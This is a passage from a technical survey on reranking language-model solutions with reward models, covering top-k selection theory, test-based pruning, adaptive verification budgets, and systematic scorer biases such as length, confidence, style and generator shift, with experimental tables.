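1. Sample N solutions and group them by final answer.
2. Compute the share of the pool that gives each answer.
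3. Drop every answer whose share is below a threshold α.
4. Return the k remaining answers with the highest scores.

In their experiments, an answer's score is the average score of all solutions that give it. Averaging removes much of the independent noise for common answers, so answers that occur only once or twice are the most likely to reach an extreme score by luck, and the third step removes them.

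The theory assumes a single best answer y* with true reward 1, and it limits the scorer's error in two ways. The first is ε, the root-mean-square error over the generator's own answers, as in Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N. The second is the error on the best answer alone:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} = |\hat r(y^{*}) - r^{*}(y^{*})|$$

where r̂ is the scorer's estimate and r* the true reward. The two can differ greatly. If the correct answer makes up 1 percent of samples and the scorer underrates it by 0.5, this adds only 0.0025 to ε², so ε could be as low as 0.05.

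The difficulty of a problem enters through the coverage coefficient

$$C^{*} = \frac{1}{\pi(y^{*})}$$

where π(y*) is the chance that one sample gives the correct answer. If that chance is 2 percent, C* is 50. Regret is the true reward of y* minus that of the best answer on the shortlist, which for plain correctness averages out to the miss rate. With α = 3/(4C*) and enough samples, Di and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

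$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\varepsilon^2}{k}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound. When C* is at least 2k, every method, however clever, has some problem on which its regret is of this order.

### Where the factor of k comes from

Suppose the shortlist misses y*. Then k other answers have scores at least as high as y*'s, which is at least 1 − ε_opt. Each of them also survived the filter, so apart from bad luck in sampling, the generator gives each one with probability at least 1/(4C*). Let Δ be the smallest of the scorer's errors on these k answers. Together they contribute at least kΔ²/(4C*) to the mean squared error, so

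$$\frac{k\,\Delta^2}{4C^{*}} \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad \Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{4C^{*}\varepsilon^2}{k}}$$

The answer with the smallest error has a true reward of at least 1 − ε_opt − Δ, which gives the bound. A scorer with a small average error can badly overrate only a few common answers, and it would have to overrate more of them to fill a longer shortlist.

The same argument explains why ε_opt doesn't shrink with k. It is an error on one answer, and it lowers that answer's score relative to all the others at once. Di and colleagues construct a worst case with 2k answers that all score 1 − ε_opt. That score is correct for every answer except one, whose true reward is 1. Because the scores are identical, any k picks miss the best answer half the time on average, and each miss loses ε_opt in reward.

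This worst case has two features that limit its practical meaning. The number of rivals grows along with the shortlist, whereas on a particular problem with a fixed set of answers, a long enough list always reaches y*. The rivals are also almost as good as y*. If answers are simply right or wrong, a wrong answer needs an error of at least 1 − ε_opt to outrank the correct one, and the number m of common wrong answers that do so must satisfy

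$$m \le \frac{4C^{*}\varepsilon^2}{(1-\varepsilon_{\text{opt}})^2}$$

With C* = 50, ε = 0.1 and ε_opt = 0.2, at most three wrong answers can be ahead of the correct one, so a shortlist of four always includes it if the shares in the pool are close to the true probabilities.

### The worst case for plain ranking

Without the filter, the regret of ranking by score alone can be of order

$$\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{k}}\right\}$$

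once N is at least C*. In the construction behind this result, the scorer overrates 2k rare answers, which together make up a fraction 4k/N of the generator's output. A pool of N solutions contains about 4k of them, usually enough to include k different ones and fill the shortlist. As at k = 1, large errors on such rare answers barely raise the average error.

The ratio N/k also appears in the top-k bound, although the two results rest on different assumptions. In both, the shortlist must grow in proportion to the pool, or the guarantee weakens. The frequency filter replaces N with C*, which doesn't change as the pool grows. With C* = 50, ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the filtered method's term is 0.22 for any sufficiently large pool, ignoring constants. The term for plain ranking is 0.71 at N = 500 and reaches its maximum of 1 at N = 1,000.

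Huang and colleagues' matching upper bound covers only k = 1. Nobody has one for longer lists, and Di and colleagues suspect that plain ranking can't achieve the full 1/√k improvement. Ranking by frequency alone can fail more badly, because k inferior answers that are common enough can push y* off the list. This can happen even with a perfect scorer to weight the votes, and sampling more solutions doesn't help.

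The guarantee for the filtered method needs a large pool. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 2 percent, so the theorem's threshold is 1.5 percent. In a pool of 500, the correct answer appears ten times on average and must appear at least eight times to pass, so the filter drops it about one time in five. In a pool of 5,000, the filter drops it less than one time in 100. Setting the threshold also requires a rough estimate of the correct answer's probability, which is unknown for a new problem.

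### What the filter gains and loses

To test the method, Di and colleagues generated solutions with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a shortlist drawn from a pool of 500 solutions included a correct answer. Under every method, the answers on a shortlist are distinct. AIME24 is a set of 30 problems from a selective American school contest.

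| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, score only | 83.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| MATH-500, threshold 0.005 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500, frequency only | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| AIME24, score only | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| AIME24, threshold 0.003 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| AIME24, threshold 0.015 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
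| AIME24, frequency only | 36.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 |

On MATH-500, the filter and the longer shortlist largely fix the same errors. The filter adds 3.2 points (16 problems) at k = 1 but only 0.2 points (one problem) at k = 10. Lengthening the shortlist from one answer to ten adds 6.4 points to plain ranking. At k = 10, ranking by frequency does exactly as well as ranking by score, so the reward model contributes nothing measurable there.

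AIME24 is harder, and the scorer matters more. Ranking by frequency alone does much worse at every k. A threshold of 0.003 removes only answers that occur once in 500 solutions, and it helps at k = 2 and 3 without lowering the result at k = 10. A threshold of 0.015 requires eight occurrences, and it lowers the result at k = 10 from 73.3 to 60.0 percent. On four of the 30 problems, the scorer had put the correct answer in the top ten, but the filter removed it for being rare.

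A frequency filter therefore suits short lists and problems the generator solves fairly often. A long shortlist gives less reason to drop candidates. The best threshold also differed between benchmarks and values of k, and choosing it from this table relies on already knowing the correct answers.

### Pruning programs with a few tests

A quick test can shrink the pool with less risk. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, so removing it never discards a correct solution. Orlanski and colleagues ran a few tests on every program and used their ORM to rank only those that passed. On CodeContests, with a 7-billion-parameter generator, they measured how often the top-ranked of 64 programs was correct.

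| Programs removed before ranking | Chosen by the 1.5-billion-parameter ORM | Chosen by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| Those with syntax errors | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Those that fail the first test | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Those that fail any of the first ten tests | 18.1% | 17.1% |

Running the full test suite on every program gives 20.7 percent, which is the coverage of these pools. A single test provides most of the improvement toward that figure, and the ORM then adds about one point over a simple vote. On HumanEval, after ten tests, the vote scored 92.5 percent and the ORM 90.1 percent.

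The Gaussian model may explain why. With a margin of 2, removing 90 of 99 wrong solutions doubles the top-1 recall of a single correct solution, if the removed solutions are no easier to outrank than the rest. With a longer shortlist, pruning can also make the ranking irrelevant. If only ten programs survive the tests and the shortlist has ten places, all ten are included, so recall equals coverage.

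Pruning also saves money. At January 2026 cloud prices, judging 100,000 CodeContests programs costs about $28 with the full test suite and $1.30 to $2.40 with a few tests followed by the ORM. The choice of tests for the filter hardly mattered, since random subsets let through similar shares of wrong programs.

However, the tests came from the benchmark's own suite, so the filter is a partial oracle check. AlphaCode's filter, by contrast, used only the examples in the problem statement, which any contestant can see. A programmer with no tests can't prune this way. Checking for syntax errors gained almost nothing, because the ORM already ranked programs with those errors near the bottom.

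### Choosing k during the search

So far k has been fixed in advance, but a user who can run the oracle check one solution at a time doesn't need to fix it. Dughmi and colleagues first work out what to do if one knows the probability h(r) that a solution with score r is correct. The cheapest policy looks at each new solution once, checks it if h(r) is above a threshold τ, and otherwise discards it. With c_rew and c_ver again the costs of a sample and a check, the threshold solves

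$$c_{\text{ver}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{h(R) - \tau,\, 0\}\right] = \tau\, c_{\text{rew}}$$

and the expected total cost is c_ver/τ.

For example, suppose a sample costs 1 and a check costs 10. A tenth of all samples get a high score and are correct half the time, while the rest are always wrong. The equation becomes 0.5 − τ = τ, so τ is 0.25 and the expected cost is 40. A direct count gives the same result, since finding a high score takes ten samples on average, the check brings the cost to 20, and half of these attempts fail, so success takes two attempts on average. A solution with a 20 percent chance of being correct wouldn't be worth checking, because the money would be better spent on new samples.

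This ideal policy needs no shortlist. Ranking becomes useful when nobody knows h, and the paper's algorithm, called ADAP, handles that case in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of new solutions, score them, and add them to the pool.
2. Rank everything in the pool that has not yet had a check.
3. Check the top few, and stop if one passes.
4. Otherwise remove the failures and start a new round with roughly twice the budget.

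When a check costs ten times as much as a sample, the paper's formulas give 8 samples and up to 6 checks in the first round. The second round has 32 samples and up to 12 checks, the third has 64 and up to 24, and both numbers double each round after that. Good solutions from early rounds stay in the pool, so a correct one that just missed the first shortlist can still be shortlisted later. Under monotonicity, the expected cost is at most 154 times that of the ideal policy. This constant is too large to usefully predict the actual cost, but it is the same for easy and hard problems.

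The experiments used the HMMT and LiveCodeBench pools of 512 solutions described earlier. For coding, the top-ranked program was correct several times as often as a random one, and top-k recall was higher than with random choice across the range of short lists. The gain in maths was smaller, as expected from the AUCs. Ranking and random choice must have the same recall at k = 512, because the shortlist is then the whole pool.

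The table compares ADAP with the cheapest budget that would have worked in each trial, chosen with hindsight.

| | Samples, maths | Checks, maths | Samples, coding | Checks, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest budget in hindsight | 140.7 | 46.1 | 92.4 | 8.7 |
| ADAP | 273.5 | 154.6 | 140.4 | 60.7 |

If j wrong solutions outrank the first correct one, finding it takes j + 1 checks. Based on the hindsight figures, a shortlist of ten would have been about right for the average coding problem and much too short for the average maths problem, although a few very hard problems can raise such averages a lot.

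When each check counted as ten samples, ADAP used three times the hindsight budget in maths and about four times in coding. No real method can match the hindsight budget, because choosing it requires knowing the oracle's verdicts in advance. A fairer comparison is with one fixed pair of N and k for all problems. The smallest budget at which a fixed pair succeeded every time was 2.9 times ADAP's in maths and 5.5 times ADAP's in coding. With the same average budget as ADAP, the best fixed pair succeeded in 74 percent of the maths trials and 88 percent of the coding trials.

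The maths figures could probably be much lower. ADAP uses only the scores, not the solutions themselves, so it can check a solution whose answer is 42 dollars, find that it fails, and then check another with the same answer. Skipping answers that have already failed would avoid these repeated checks.

All these figures cover only problems with at least one correct solution among the 512, and so exclude more than half of the maths problems and 246 of the 329 coding problems. ADAP stops only when a solution passes the check, so on a problem the generator can't solve, it keeps doubling its budget until someone stops it.

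## Systematic errors of learned scorers used as rerankers

A slightly longer shortlist lets in correct solutions that narrowly missed the top places, and averaging repeated scores makes narrow misses rarer. Neither helps much if the scorer reliably overrates a whole class of wrong solutions, because an error of that kind is part of latent quality. If the scorer adds b to every solution that contains a certain mistake, the margin over those solutions falls from γ to

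$$\gamma' = \gamma - b$$

which is negative when b is larger than γ.

Suppose 15 of 100 solutions share an overrated mistake that puts them one standard deviation of the noise above the only correct solution, and the other 84 score far below. With Gaussian noise, the correct solution still reaches the top ten 26 percent of the time. Averaging 16 independent scores per solution cuts the noise to a quarter, so the correct solution is less likely to outscore the wrong ones by chance, and it reaches the top ten less than 0.1 percent of the time. After averaging, a shortlist of 12 is hardly better, but a shortlist of 16 always includes the correct solution because only 15 wrong ones can score above it.

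### Scoring a solution without its question

A correct solution has to answer the question asked, and its steps have to follow from one another. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much each requirement affects a reward model's score. They removed the question, removed the first or last half of the steps, or left only the final answer. They also paired the whole solution with a different question, or replaced the numbers in its question with random ones. Removing the question changed the scores least.

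Removing the question also changed the rankings least. With 4 to 32 solutions per problem from MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the ranking without the question had a higher Spearman correlation with the original ranking than any other altered version. The correlation rose with the number of solutions per problem. The table gives best-of-N accuracy in percent, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

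| What the scorer received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions, 7B PRM, N = 16 | Llama-3.2-1B solutions, 8B ORM, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps missing | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Solution with another question | 64.7 | 24.0 |

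The right-hand column is more informative because the PRM gained only three points to begin with. The ORM gained 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so about 70 percent of its gain came from the solution alone.

This matters for solutions based on a misreading of the problem. The steps in solution A to the cable-package problem are consistent with each other, and the mistake shows only when they are checked against the word "each" in the question. A scorer that mostly checks whether the steps fit together will therefore rate A about as highly as B.

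The evidence does not fully support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models assess coherence rather than whether a solution follows from its question. A solution usually repeats the numbers and the goal of its question, so removing the question removes little information. Scores also change substantially when the question doesn't fit the solution. On GSM8K, putting random numbers in the question changed the scores more than removing the question did. Pairing solutions with another question brought the ORM down to 24.0 percent, roughly what a random choice gives. Even a good scorer has no basis for ranking one solution above another when every solution in the pool is irrelevant to the question.

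*Poolwise* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in preference reward models. The models scored a chat response higher with its own prompt than with substituted prompts 94 to 97 percent of the time. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the original prompt scored higher than random prompts no more often than chance. Xu and colleagues did not count how many top-ranked wrong solutions are coherent answers to a slightly different question, which would test the misreading problem directly. To fix the problem, they suggest training scorers on altered problems so that the same solution is correct for one question and incorrect for another.

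### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An ORM learns from an automatic check of the final answer, which sometimes passes flawed solutions and sometimes fails correct ones. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies cases in which a small Qwen model reached the right answer through a flawed solution. In some, the error cancels out, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks for |x|. Others divide by x without checking that x isn't zero, or reach the right number by coincidence. In a "miracle step", the correct expression appears after invalid reasoning, with no derivation. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that grades the result and the derivation separately, includes a solution that ends in 2π × 2 = 4π and matches the reference only by chance.

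A solution that reaches the right answer through an unexplained jump doesn't lower measured top-k recall when it ranks first, since the oracle check accepts it too. But training an ORM on such solutions can lower recall on other problems. If 80 percent of the unexplained jumps in the training data lead to the right answer, because the problems are easy, the ORM learns to score such jumps at about 0.8. On a harder problem, where only 5 percent of jumps succeed, a wrong solution with a confidently stated jump can still outscore a careful, correct one.

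Checks that compare answers by fixed rules mostly make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that at least 99 percent of the maths answers these checks accept are correct, but that they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct maths answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation.

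Whether such errors disturb a ranking depends on where they fall. Let q be the true probability that a solution is correct, u the share of correct solutions that the check rejects, and v the share of wrong ones that it accepts. With unlimited training data, the ORM learns to output

$$v + (1 - u - v)\,q$$

If u and v are the same for all solutions and add up to less than 1, this rises with q. The scores are then wrong as probabilities but still rank the solutions correctly. Even a check that rejects half of all correct answers at random does not permanently distort the ranking.

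Rejections that depend on notation change the order of the solutions. Suppose the answer checker accepts every correct answer in ordinary notation, rejects 80 percent of correct answers in unusual notation, and never accepts a wrong answer. A solution in unusual notation that is certainly correct then gets a score of 0.2. It ranks below a solution in ordinary notation that has only a 30 percent chance of being correct (q = 0.3), which gets a score of 0.3. Improving the answer checker prevents this error and takes less work than correcting the scorer afterwards.

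Checking the labels with a second method can help scorers detect flawed reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies PRMs trained on automatic step labels. The usual method generates eight continuations from a step and labels the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. These labels have the same flaw as outcome labels, because a continuation can recover from a wrong step or get lucky. The researchers kept a solution for training only if a language-model judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40 percent of the data. PRMs trained on this data found errors much better than those trained on all the continuation labels, but best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

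### Length, confidence and style

Length and polish often accompany quality in the answers people prefer, so a reward model can learn to reward length and polish directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, isolated the effect of length using GSM8K problems. For each problem, they took a wrong solution and a correct one, both about 180 words long, and had a language model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. An unbiased scorer would rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

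All five reward models tested failed this test, but not in the same direction. The oldest did no better than chance on the short correct solutions and much better on the long ones. Several newer models did worse on the long solutions than on the short ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

A confident tone can also raise an answer's score. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percent on average, and all five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. When a user suggested a wrong answer on questions the models otherwise got right, they favoured the wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time.

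Fein and colleagues repair the length bias without retraining. They record the model's final internal activations for long and short versions of the same correct solutions, subtract the average of the short ones from the average of the long ones, and scale the difference to a unit vector p. For a new solution with activation h, they compute the reward from

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which has no component along p. The same method works for the hedging bias. It failed for agreement with the user, because the direction that carries the bias also carries useful information about correctness.

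With 64 solutions per GSM8K problem, the length repair reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length within a pool from 0.076 to 0.007. Best-of-64 accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. A short calculation explains why. If length has nothing to do with correctness, a correlation ρ accounts for a fraction ρ² of the variation in scores, and removing it widens the gap between correct and wrong solutions, in units of noise, by a factor of

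$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The figure is 0.3 percent for ρ = 0.076 and only 9 percent even for ρ = 0.4. One model's solutions to the same problem rarely differ in length as much as 171 and 477 words do, so a bias that looks severe in a constructed test can be nearly harmless in a real pool.

The bias does more harm in other pools. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that PRMs score a reasoning step higher after a language model makes it longer without changing its content. To correct this, they train a second network to estimate how much of the score comes from wordiness, then subtract that estimate and a small penalty per token. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy in percent for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the average length of the chosen solutions.

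| Scorer | MATH-500 | Length | GSM-Plus | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8 | 556 | 71.0 | 325 |
| With a length penalty only | 44.8 | 495 | 71.5 | 300 |
| With the estimator, no joint training | 48.0 | 370 | 72.1 | 259 |
| With PRM and estimator trained together | 49.2 | 313 | 73.8 | 203 |

The penalty alone shortens the chosen solutions but barely improves them, so the padded style that accompanies length does more harm than length itself. Joint training added 0.2 to 1.9 points with two weaker generators.

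A scorer's preference for style has more effect when the pool is larger. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) ranked chat responses with four preference reward models and found that the chosen responses contained bold text and lists more often as the number of samples grew. Someone who knows what a scorer favours can also add those features to a wrong solution, so a scorer that ranks ordinary samples well may still fail on text written to raise its score.

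### A change of generator

Changing the model that writes the solutions may change the scores even if the scorer stays the same. This is why a stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often in Iyengar's tests, until he set a separate threshold for each model so that 90 percent of that model's correct answers passed.

Suppose wrong solutions score 0 on average and correct ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.72 accepts 90 percent of the correct solutions and 24 percent of the wrong ones. Now suppose a new generator's solutions all score one point higher. The old threshold accepts 61 percent of the new generator's wrong solutions. Raising the threshold to 1.72 brings that back to 24 percent. Ranking the new generator's solutions needs no adjustment, because a uniform shift doesn't change their order.

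Scores also shift between prompts. *Poolwise* found that mean reward was lower, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, for responses to longer prompts in all 17 reward models it examined. This shift can also cause errors when one score threshold is used across prompts, but it doesn't affect the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

The problem returns when a pool mixes solutions from two generators. If the stronger model's scores are higher by c, a correct solution by the weaker model has a margin of only γ − c over the stronger model's wrong ones. The table gives the expected number of wrong solutions ranked above the only correct one in a pool with 50 solutions from each model.

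| Author of the correct solution | No shift | Stronger model's scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| Stronger model | 7.8 | 4.7 |

The shift helps when the stronger model solved the problem and hurts when only the weaker one did. People add a second model to a pool mainly to solve problems the first one can't, so the shift hurts on the kind of problem that mixing models was meant to solve.

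Removing the shift completely isn't ideal either, because a stronger model's solution really is more likely to be correct. In this example, if the stronger model is right 60 percent of the time and the weaker one 30 percent, Bayes' rule gives an ideal shift of

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right) \approx 0.63$$

The correct shift is therefore above zero but somewhat below one point. Setting it correctly requires a sample of labelled solutions from both generators. Iyengar's experiments with mixed generators used test suites and simulated checks, so they don't show how much reward models lose this way.

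Part of the shift may come from writing style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. The reward models thus give higher rewards to some language models' styles than to others', regardless of which language model is better.

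A new generator can also change the ranking within its own pool if the shift in scores isn't uniform. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained a PRM on solutions by a fairly weak maths model and used it to rank solutions by stronger ones. The gains were smaller for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The paper's explanation is that the weak model often failed to finish from a good step, so the step got a low label. A stronger generator can finish from such steps, but the PRM still scores them low. With another strong generator, 64 samples did not give the best result. Separate thresholds can't fix this, and the scorer needs training data from the new generator.

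### A change of domain

A scorer that works on one subject may fail on another. On MATH-500, picking the solution with the highest Weaver score clearly beat selection by language-model judges, which was right about 81 percent of the time, but on GPQA it did worse than a single judge call. GPQA also differs from MATH-500 in difficulty and answer format, so the subject may not be the cause. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' own experiments, which used a newer generator, the best single reward model chose correctly on more than half of the GPQA questions, so reward models don't fail on science questions in general. Iyengar advises trying the candidate selectors on a small labelled sample before choosing one.

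Training on more subjects is another remedy. Lee and colleagues trained scorers on all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, which range from law to physics, and compared them with scorers trained on a single subject. Single-subject training lowered best-of-16 accuracy sharply for discriminative scorers (a little more for ORMs than for PRMs) and only slightly for generative ones. Poor transfer between subjects can't explain the drop, because each single-subject scorer was tested on the subject it was trained on. The result suggests that discriminative scorers need a lot of data and can learn from other subjects' examples.

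### Does scoring the steps help?

A PRM seems like the right fix for many of these errors. Because it scores each step, it should catch a miracle step, and the rules of sound reasoning should carry over from one subject to another. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues supported this view when they found that PRMs trained on human labels outperformed ORMs in mathematics.

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs, all built on the same base models. In mathematics, they got the same result as Lightman and colleagues for discriminative scorers. The smaller discriminative ORM did worse than majority voting. On the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the generative ORM did best overall, the discriminative ORM and PRM performed about equally, and the generative PRM did badly. This order held for solutions from several other generators, including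 one much larger than the model that produced the scorers' training solutions.

One reason process reward models (PRMs) misjudge solutions is that they usually learn to treat everything after the first error as wrong, even though reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. In the maths test data, 15.3 percent of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer. PRMs judged these solutions especially poorly, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones.

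Longer solutions also give a PRM more chances to reject a correct step. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct steps, independently, it will reject at least one step in 18 percent of fully correct ten-step solutions and 64 percent of fully correct 50-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's squared error on the logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. However, the ORM result assumes that the variance of the ORM's errors doesn't depend on length, so part of the contrast follows from that assumption.

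The measurements support the length explanation only for the generative PRM. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the scorer's gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the discriminative PRM.

The labels may also explain the result. The maths PRMs learned from human annotations, while a language model labelled the steps for the 14 subjects. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels, the discriminative PRM got much worse. The generative PRM tolerated wrong labels but lost training data, because the filter kept only checks that agreed with the label on every step, and such checks are hard to write for long solutions. The filter left 94,156 checks for the generative PRM and 171,780 for the generative ORM, and the remaining examples were much shorter than the solutions in the test. The comparison therefore shows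 that PRMs trained on a language model's labels lose their advantage outside mathematics, but not how PRMs with expert labels in law or medicine would perform.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, changed the assumption about errors instead. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step t: α_t, that the step breaks a valid argument, and β_t, that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the argument is valid after step t is

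$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

starting from p₀ = 1. Suppose a solution to the cable-package problem misprices the bundle, with α = 0.9, and a later step notices and corrects this, with α = 0 and β = 0.8. The probability falls to 0.1 and then recovers to 0.82, whereas taking the smallest step score would leave it at 0.1. Because the last value depends on all the earlier ones, final-answer labels can train the whole chain. Gan and colleagues needed only a fifth of the human step labels in Lightman and colleagues' data set, and their model selected solutions better than earlier PRMs in mathematics. They did not test it on law or biology.

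PRMs share some of the ORM's weaknesses. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that both discriminative and generative PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. One cause is that even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error, so correct labels dominate the training data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues noticed that many existing PRMs often give the lowest score in a solution to the final-answer step, which means they had in effect become ORMs.

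### Benchmark accuracy and reranking gains

People who need a reranker often choose the reward model that scores best on a public benchmark for ranking a good response above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) supports this practice. Scores on its benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-N performance across a range of tasks, and its maths section predicted performance on GSM8K, MATH and a set of programming problems particularly well. The correlation was weaker for following precise instructions and for factual questions about obscure subjects.

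Other studies disagree, but some of their evidence is thin. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation with best-of-N performance was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two others, all concerning individual users' preferences. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few models a correlation of 0.26 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared only three training methods, on data from three sources. The method with the highest accuracy on pairs of responses was also the best at choosing from four responses, even when the test data came from a different source than the training data.

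Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found the opposite order in mathematics. They trained PRMs on different step labels, then measured best-of-8 accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and F1 on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. F1 combines the scorer's success on solutions with and without an error.

| Source of the step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
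|---|---|---|
| Continuations, public data set | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data set | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, new data set | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the scorers that find errors better rerank worse. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Best-of-N gives these full credit, so a tolerant scorer can do better than a strict one. The explanation is plausible, but the reversal rests on differences of a point or less in best-of-8 accuracy, and the first row doesn't fit the pattern, since that scorer came last on both tests. All four scorers did worse than majority voting, which reached 66.2 percent. The firmer conclusion is that a large improvement in finding errors, from 40 to 57, did not improve reranking.

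A benchmark can also mislead because its wrong answers differ from the generator's. If a share w_j of the wrong answers is of kind j, and the scorer ranks the correct answer above that kind with probability A_j, its overall accuracy on pairs is

$$A = \sum_j w_j A_j$$

The benchmark's authors determine the shares in their test, while in a reranking pool they depend on the generator.

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, measured the consequences for models that judge statements about videos. The wrong statements either denied that an event in the video happened or accepted the event but changed a detail, such as calling partly hidden jars "fully visible". Selecting the model that did best on denials gave a different model than selecting the one that did best on details, with the following accuracy in percent on videos not used for selection.

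| Scorer chosen for its accuracy on | Accuracy on denials | Accuracy on changed details |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 81.9 | 54.1 |
| Changed details | 55.8 | 63.0 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of wrong details and denials, the first scorer would score 68 percent and the second 59 percent. The second is better only if wrong details make up more than about 75 percent of the wrong answers. Weng and Huang checked 100 wrong answers from a real generator and found 73 with wrong details, three denials and 24 of other kinds. Wrong details are therefore 96 percent of the errors of the two kinds in the benchmark, so the second scorer is the right choice.

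The first scorer, the open vision-language model InternVL, also had an advantage on denials that depended little on the videos. It rejected about three-quarters of them without seeing the video, probably because a flat statement that something never happened is usually the wrong option in such a test.

The two researchers then had the generator write five answers for each of 400 videos and let each scorer pick one. Without reranking, 44 percent of the answers were correct, and coverage was about 72 percent. InternVL raised accuracy to about 48 percent, and Qwen3-VL, which had the best accuracy on changed details, raised it to a little over 53 percent. InternVL therefore closed about 15 percent of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage, and Qwen3-VL closed about 33 percent.
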